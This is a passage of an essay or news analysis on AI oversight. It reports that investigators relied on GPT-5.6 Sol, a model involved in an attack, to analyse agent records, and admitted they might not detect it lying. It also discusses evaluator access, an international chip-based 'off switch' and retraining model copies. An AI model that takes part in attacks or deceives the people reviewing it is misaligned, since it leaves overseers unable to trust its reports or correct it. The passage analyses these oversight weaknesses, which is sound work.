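The investigators had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but, Mother Jones reports, wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". A human reviewer is a weak safeguard when he shares a false belief with the people he is checking, and a copy of the same model may be weaker still. OpenAI did share more than a thousand complete records of the agents' reasoning, and it invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data.

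METR wants future investigators to have broader access, including the ability to run the models involved and examine their training data. This would make their findings more reliable, but the decision would still rest with the company unless a government could act on the findings. Evaluators who can only publish a report don't reduce the number of dangerous actors unless someone acts on it.

The most drastic nuclear safeguard was the Soviet command system, which in peacetime physically could not carry out a launch order. Barnett and Scher propose something similar for AI, an international "off switch" that would let governments stop dangerous development everywhere if they agreed to. It would depend largely on controlling the specialised chips that developers need. They admit that it would be difficult to build and not a complete strategy. A large practical difference is that the Soviet missiles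 could not be launched until Moscow turned the system on, whereas AI development would continue until rival governments agreed to stop it.

Copies of a model have one advantage over missile officers, because a developer that finds a dangerous tendency in a model can retrain it and replace every copy it still controls. The Navy could not correct a fault in one technician's character and have the correction spread to everyone else at the base. Retraining works only if the developer finds the problem in time, and it does nothing about copies that other people have already downloaded.
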